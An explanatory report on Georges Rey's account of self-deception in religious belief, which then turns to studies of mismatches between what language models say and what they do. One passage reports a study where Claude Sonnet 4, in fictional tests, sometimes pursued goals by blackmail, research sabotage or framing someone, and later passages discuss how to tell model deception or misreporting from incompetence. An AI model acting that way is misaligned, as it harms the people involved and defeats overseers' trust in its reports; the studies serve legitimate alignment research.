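Rey applies the view most ambitiously to religion. In "Meta-atheism", he proposes that many Western adults who know some standard science and profess belief in God are deceiving themselves. They mean what they say, but at some level they think it is false. Rey came to this idea while teaching the traditional arguments for God's existence to beginners. He thought the arguments so bad that he doubted they had really persuaded people as clever as Aquinas and Descartes, and then he began to doubt whether anyone believed the conclusion. He suspects a motive, rather than stupidity, because intelligent people go on professing their faith after they have understood what is wrong with the arguments.

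Rey is not accusing these people of insincerity, which he defines as a gap between what people say and what they avow. Self-deception is a gap between what they avow and what they believe. Suppose three people recite the same creed in church:

| Person | Says aloud | Avows | Centrally believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devout | God exists | God exists | God exists |
| Self-deceived | God exists | God exists | God does not exist |
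| Insincere | God exists | God does not exist | God does not exist |

The insincere person might be a politician who needs religious voters but would admit to his wife, or in an anonymous survey, that he doesn't believe. A promise of confidentiality wouldn't change the self-deceived person's answer, so Rey has to look for evidence in how people reason and behave. He lists eleven peculiarities of religious thought that he thinks self-deception helps to explain.

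One of these is resistance to detail. When people discussed whether O. J. Simpson had murdered his former wife, they expected the story to connect with facts about cars, airports and DNA. If someone suggested another killer, they wanted to know where that person's fingerprints were. But when Rey asks believers how God produced light by saying "Let there be light", or whether God designed whole animals or only their DNA, they tell him not to take the story literally, appeal to mystery or, most often, giggle. They react as if he had asked what Hamlet ate for breakfast. Rey concludes that they treat the story more like fiction than fact.

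A sincere believer could say that the questions are silly because God is not like a human engineer, and a being without a body has no tongue and needs no blueprints. Levy (2024), in *Believing in Shmeliefs*, makes a similar point about other strange professions of belief: the content of the beliefs can explain much of the evidence that people don't really hold them. This explains the giggling well, but it is less successful with Rey's observation that people who regard evolution as God's method show no interest in using the fossil record to find out when and where he intervened.

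Rey is also suspicious of appeals to mystery. Nobody would accept being arrested for murder on the ground that it is a mystery how he could have done it. Believers who say that God's ways are unknowable also claim to know what he approves of and whether he answers prayers, so they seem to plead ignorance only when the evidence is against them. People do accept mysteries about how plants grow or how thoughts move the body, but in those cases they have overwhelming evidence that these things happen.

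The believer can reply that she does have evidence. She may think she has felt God's presence, and she may trust him as she would trust an old friend whose recent conduct she can't explain. Rey considers religious experience very weak evidence, since many hypotheses more modest than God's existence could account for it. But even if he is right, she may have overestimated the evidence, and a bad reason can still produce a real belief. Rey therefore needs to show that she has noticed how bad her reason is. His argument depends on the claim that anyone with an ordinary high-school education can see this, and a sincere believer would deny that claim.

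Rey's most vivid evidence comes from grief. He imagines a loving, religious couple who are both seriously ill. In one version, the wife is leaving for a luxurious convalescent hospital, where her husband will join her in two years. In the other, she is about to die, and he expects to follow her in two years. Rey argues that if the husband believed in heaven, he should be at least as glad in the second case as in the first. Yet Rey is sure that the husband would mourn like anyone else, and points out that it would be absurd to perform Mozart's Requiem for someone who had gone to a resort.

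However, a husband whose wife is at a resort can telephone her. If she has died, he faces two years of silence even if he is certain of a reunion, and he may not be certain. Emotions are also a poor guide to belief. Porcher mentions Hume's example of a man hanging in a cage at a great height, who trembles although he acknowledges that the cage will hold him. Grief could likewise persist in someone who firmly believes that he will see his wife again.

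Rey's remarks on prayer are more persuasive, because they concern what people choose to do. People pray for the sick, but they don't expect prayer to cure a wooden leg. Rey takes this to show that they know God won't do the impossible. If so, they resemble the businesswoman who knows which meeting to avoid. But a believer could hold that God usually works through natural causes, and so ask only for the kinds of help she thinks he gives. Rey may find this view suspiciously convenient, but it explains her choice of prayers without assuming that she secretly disbelieves.

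Berčić (2005), in *Rey's Meta-Atheism*, replied to an earlier version of the argument. Rey warns both sides against the "philosophy fallacy", the assumption that only deep philosophical theory can settle a question when common sense is enough. Berčić answers that atheists who argue at length are responding to theists' arguments. He also accepts that absence of evidence is evidence of absence, but only with qualifications that depend on the context. Rey uses this principle to argue that God's non-existence is obvious. In the 2009 version, he says that it applies after people have looked where they could reasonably expect to find evidence, which leaves room for a believer to disagree about where to look.

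Berčić's remarks about emotion and identity are a stronger objection to the psychological claim. He observes that prophets ask people to open their hearts, not their minds, and that people say they *are* Catholics or Muslims. Rey agrees that loyalty to a family or community can lead people to avow religious claims. But a woman who calls herself a Catholic out of loyalty may never have formed a view about whether God exists. She would then avow God's existence without believing in it, but she would also lack the disbelief that Rey attributes to her. Most of Rey's evidence fits her as well as it fits someone who secretly disbelieves.

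Van Leeuwen came to hold that religious belief is unlike ordinary factual belief. As Vorano reports, he contrasts people who expected computers to fail on 1 January 2000, and changed their minds when nothing happened, with cults that usually keep their beliefs after their predicted date for the end of the world has passed. What he calls religious credence responds to special authorities instead of evidence. His distinction supports Rey's suspicion that professing a religion often isn't ordinary belief, but it does not require the further claim that believers know that what they profess is false.

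### How much the label matters

Rey cares about the psychological structure, not the label, so he does not object if others call the products of self-deception beliefs. John Stuart Mill, whom Rey quotes at length as holding much the same view, did call them beliefs. Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that most Christians sincerely believe that the poor are blessed and that they should love their neighbours, but that these are dead beliefs, which do not regulate their conduct as living beliefs would.

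This concession removes part of Van Leeuwen's objection. If the business woman's confidence in her profits may count as a compartmentalised belief, it is not surprising that she sometimes acts on it. Rey also no longer limits the effects of avowal to speech. He writes that people can "avow, defend and even die for" religious claims that they know to be false at some level, so avowals can also lead to actions such as taking out a loan.

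The objection also applies to the model itself, which explained Ann by assigning her two kinds of state, one guiding her actions and the other her avowals. If both can guide her actions, Rey needs another reason not to count them as two conflicting beliefs. He can answer that they operate in separate compartments, but then his view is close to Davidson's. He also allows that there may be further levels at which self-deceived people do believe in God. Unless he can say in advance which level will govern which action, the theory can be made to fit almost any action afterward.

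Mill suggests one way to do this when he says that Christians believe their doctrines only as far as it is usual to act on them. If avowals guide action where custom expects it, that would explain why someone who professes to love the poor gives to the church collection but keeps his savings, and why an owner who says that trade is improving accepts an ordinary business loan. Under the same rule, Van Leeuwen's clearest counterexample would be an owner who quietly pledged her house against the advice of everyone she knew. Custom would not explain that, and Rey would have to admit that she believed in her profits.

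## Artificial agents whose words and actions disagree

It is hard to check which attitude produced a person's action, but researchers can change a computer program's internal states one at a time and see how its words and choices change. Some researchers have written programs to show how self-deception might work. Others have measured how often language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, recommend one thing and do another.

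### Programs that simulate self-deception

Baljinder Sahdra and Paul Thagard cite *Toward a Computational Account of Akrasia and Self-Deception* in their 2003 work, which uses a program called HOTCO (short for "hot coherence") to simulate Arthur Dimmesdale, the minister in Nathaniel Hawthorne's novel *The Scarlet Letter*. Dimmesdale has fathered a child with a married woman and lets her bear the disgrace alone. In the simulation, he comes to accept a flattering view of himself.

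HOTCO represents claims as points in a network, with positive links between claims that support each other and negative links between claims that conflict. The program repeatedly adjusts how strongly it accepts each claim until the network stops changing. What it accepts also depends on the claims' emotional values, which reflect the goals of the person being modeled.

Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that the respect of Dimmesdale's congregation adds 0.3 to the support for the claim "I am a good minister", and his secret subtracts 0.5. The total is −0.2, so the program rejects the claim on the evidence alone. If his wish to be good adds 0.4, the total becomes 0.2 and the program accepts the claim. This then affects related claims. "I keep silent out of cowardice" loses support because it conflicts with his being a good minister, while "I keep silent so that I can go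 on serving my parish" gains some. Simon and Read argue in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* that this kind of reasoning usually serves people well, but that bias can take over when particular elements dominate the network.

HOTCO has no counterpart to Rey's distinction between avowal and belief. The flattering claim is accepted into the same network that the program uses for reasoning, so the simulated Dimmesdale resembles Mele's version of Allison, whose wishes bias her into a false belief. The model fits the businesswoman who pledges her house but not the oncologist who writes farewell letters, because once the network has rejected the unwelcome belief, little of it remains to explain the letters.

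A review of Thagard's book *Hot Thought* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that HOTCO seems unable to accommodate emotional encapsulation, in which an emotion persists whatever the person thinks, like the fear of Hume's man in the cage. HOTCO tends to make feelings and beliefs consistent, whereas Rey's model allows them to remain inconsistent.

A more recent model, described in Rosenberg and Eldar's *The value of self-deception* (2026), addresses the lapse of attention that Rey's account needs but does not explain. In the model, several processes evaluate the available actions, and conflict with the others can block the action that one process favours. The blocked process can still affect the choice by drawing attention to some of the evidence, which changes what the agent believes. If the agent then takes the action, the process learns to assign a higher value to the biased attention.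 For example, a dieter might refuse cake when he compares it directly with his health, but eat it if he has been thinking about how little he had for breakfast. If this happens often enough, his appetite for cake learns to direct his attention to breakfast whenever he sees cake.

Rosenberg and Eldar ran three simulations in which agents came to value biased beliefs, stayed uncertain when uncertainty was useful, and suppressed the bias when it became harmful. A dieter who never steps on the scales stays uncertain in a similar way, so he can go on thinking that one slice makes no difference. Rosenberg and Eldar also use the model to explain optimism, procrastination and self-handicapping (putting obstacles in the way of one's own success).

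This is a promising answer to the dynamic puzzle, because the agent learns where to look without planning to fool itself. The simulations show that such learning is possible, but not that people do it. The biased attention also changes what the agent believes, so Rey would still need to explain how a person could learn to avow something while continuing to believe the opposite.

### Recommendations and choices in language models

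No one seems to have applied Rey's distinction, or the avowal view, to language models in print, so the application here is this report's own. A model's closest equivalent to an avowed attitude is what it states when asked, and its closest equivalent to a central attitude is an internal state that guides its choices across many tasks.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues found a mismatch that looks very similar to the dieter's in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025). They gave Gemma 2 27B, a fairly small model from 2024, a game with several buttons that paid out at different unknown rates. The player has 50 turns and must balance pressing the best button found so far against trying others that might be better. A standard method is to score each button by its average payout plus an uncertainty bonus, which is larger for buttons pressed less often, and then press the button with the highest score.

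Schmied and colleagues had the model write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them in 64 separate games. It identified the right button in 87 per cent of its calculations. But even when the calculation was right, it pressed the right button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64 per cent for the second figure.)

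When the researchers made the model try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the standard method, so its poor choices did not come simply from a failure to understand payouts. It had difficulty choosing an untried button, even after calculating that it should. Smaller versions of the model explored more after further training that rewarded them for good results in the game. The model's behaviour fits Haas's account of akrasia at least as well as Rey's, because a strong habit could override a correct calculation without the model having any attitude in favour of the familiar button.

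Newer models show smaller gaps between their words and actions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they gave each model the same facts and asked it to diagnose the patient or decline to. Suppose a model gives the patients in two groups a 30 per cent chance of having the condition but diagnoses only those in the first group. If more people in the first group turn out to have it, the model's decisions used information that its stated probabilities left out.

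Yamin and colleagues found such extra information in all 16 combinations of four models and four medical tasks. Adding Llama 4 Scout's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 15 per cent on average. The reduction was about 5 or 6 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and two settings of GPT-5. Yamin and colleagues write that these models "know more than they say", but that does not make them self-deceived, since doctors also notice things that they would struggle to put into a number. The test also does not rule out deliberate misreporting.

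An experiment at Anthropic, which makes Claude, suggests that what a model recommends and what it does are connected. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. On average it misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced this to 15 per cent, and training it on examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to 3 per cent.

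The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations improved the model's own conduct as much as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests. The quality of the advice mattered, since the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles for its behaviour.

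In Rey's model, a friend's lecture can strengthen the dieter's avowal without changing what he eats. By contrast, training Claude to give better advice also changed how it acted. But the same network produces both its advice and its actions, so the training may have altered a common source of the two. To show that a model's stated judgment guides its action, researchers would have to change the judgment on a particular occasion and see whether the action changes too.

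### Can models report their own states?

If models could introspect reliably, asking them would settle some of these questions. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested their introspection by inserting the internal pattern for a known concept into a running model and asking whether it noticed anything. The most capable models succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials under the best conditions.

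Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that models never reported an inserted thought when there was none, and that they detected inserted thoughts best when acting as the assistant their later training had taught them to be. The ability therefore seems to come largely from that training. But Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could often tell that something was wrong without reliably identifying what it was. The models tended to make up an answer, much as the shoppers did when they explained their choice of stockings. Rey's tags would give a person much more than this, since the woman lying awake can tell that she resents her neighbour, not just that something is on her mind.

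### An agent that recommends one courier and books another

A hypothetical agent arranges deliveries for a shop. In each of 100 trials, it compares two couriers, A and B, writes that A is better, and then books one. It books A 60 times and B 40 times.

Very different processes could produce these numbers. The agent might follow its recommendation in 20 trials and book at random in the other 80, which would give B about 40 bookings. Or B might offer a discount in exactly 40 trials, and the agent might take it every time. The agent might also have no settled view and have written "A" only because the question allowed two answers.

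How well a model's words and actions appear to agree depends heavily on the form of the question. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences, which is close to Rey's own. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the two in 24 models. They ranked 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, first by each model's stated priorities and then by its choices in dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the rankings was about 0.2 when it had to pick a side every time. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract questions. When models could also avoid choosing in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few definite choices remained. Much of an apparent gap between words and actions may therefore come from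 forcing a model to state a preference it doesn't have.

Suppose the courier agent still recommends A when it is free to say "it depends". There are then at least four explanations of the 40 bookings:

| Diagnosis | What happens in the 40 trials | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | The agent fails to carry out its own recommendation | The errors disappear when the booking form is simpler |
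| Insincerity | The agent takes B to be better and writes "A" to mislead the reader | The recommendation changes when misleading the reader would achieve nothing |
| Akrasia | The agent judges A to be better and could book A, but books B | A discount from B changes the bookings but not the recommendation, and a modest incentive gets the agent to book A |
| Self-deception | The agent has strong evidence for B, but a motive leads it to go on sincerely recommending A | The agent recommends A even in private notes, and avoids reading B's delivery records |

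Asking the agent afterwards which courier it really thought was better would not prove that it had been insincere, because the later answer doesn't establish what it believed earlier. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes this point about an experiment by Wu and colleagues, who compared a model's answer with its later answer to a simpler question. To show that a model set out to deceive, researchers need more than a pattern of one-sided errors. They must show that the prospect of misleading someone helped cause the statement, and that the aim of misleading them was the model's own.

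Akrasia requires more than a stated judgment. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) discusses a related failing, in which an agent believes something while judging that the belief is unjustified. A model may make conflicting statements merely because it received different prompts. Agolli would attribute the conflict to the agent only if the belief guides its reasoning and actions, and the judgment affects how it qualifies its reports and whether it asks for a check.

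Agolli also proposes an experiment to test whether the two states are separate. Researchers would change the internal signal behind the belief and see whether the belief changes while the judgment stays the same. They would then change the evidence behind the judgment and see whether the reverse happens. For the courier agent, the second step would mean supplying new evidence of A's punctuality, which should make the agent's recommendation firmer without changing its bookings. Passing both steps would show that the agent has two separately controlled states but, as with the dieter, not whether the recommendation is a judgment in the full sense.

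An akratic agent may also be better off ignoring its own judgment. Agolli imagines an agent with 1,000 conclusions that a reliable critic has questioned. The agent correctly judges whether a conclusion is well founded in 920 cases. But it keeps 101 conclusions that it judges unfounded, because it relies on an internal signal that its judgment cannot use. Of these, 57 are well founded, so forcing the agent to drop all 101 would remove more good conclusions than bad ones. Like Arpaly's chemistry student, the agent does better by acting on information that its explicit judgment leaves out.

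Something similar is true if the courier agent is self-deceived, since B really is the better choice on its evidence and the 40 bookings are the sensible ones. The motive is the hardest thing to establish. If the agent's developer had trained it on thousands of documents praising A, that would explain why it writes "A is better", but it wouldn't show that the agent has a goal that the claim serves. There would be better evidence of a motive if the agent protected the claim in whatever way the situation allowed, by skipping B's records in one trial and dismissing them as out of date in another, and stopped once none of its goals depended on A's reputation.

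### Do language models have central attitudes at all?

Every diagnosis except incompetence assumes that the agent believes or prefers something apart from what it writes. A sceptic can deny this. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context easily alters what a language model seems to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If the courier agent's preferences change with every prompt, there may be no stable attitude for its recommendation to conflict with.

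The best reply is *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026). Smolin and Wilder asked nine models about kidney disease, the identity of the hidden werewolf in a party game, and the results of social science experiments. Each area had 500 cases, with 16 questions about each case. Some questions asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test a patient or accept a bet. They then used some of a model's answers to infer its degree of belief, a single number, and used that to predict its other answers.

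This worked well for the most capable models. The predictions typically ranked two cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It worked much worse for weak models, which also tended to act only at a higher probability when the researchers described the same decision as a bet. So the sceptic may be right about weak models, but strong ones behave as though many different answers come from a fairly stable belief.

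Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and then state a probability. About half the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which passage of reasoning came before the answer. This suggests that a central attitude may belong to a model in a particular conversation, and not to the model in general. It doesn't show that the models had no beliefs, because people also reach different conclusions when they think a problem through differently.

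Rey would probably want more than successful prediction, because on the computational theory of mind a belief is an internal representation with a certain role, and a system could behave as if it had one without having it. Agolli cites some evidence of the right kind, a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues, which found that representations of confidence inside language models help cause the models' decisions not to answer, although a level of confidence is much simpler than a belief about couriers.

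The reply makes it harder to find Rey's dieter in a machine, because the models with the strongest claim to central attitudes are the ones whose words and decisions agree most closely. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers together. But these tasks gave the models no obvious reason to favour one answer over another, and people also usually say what they believe when they have no such reason.
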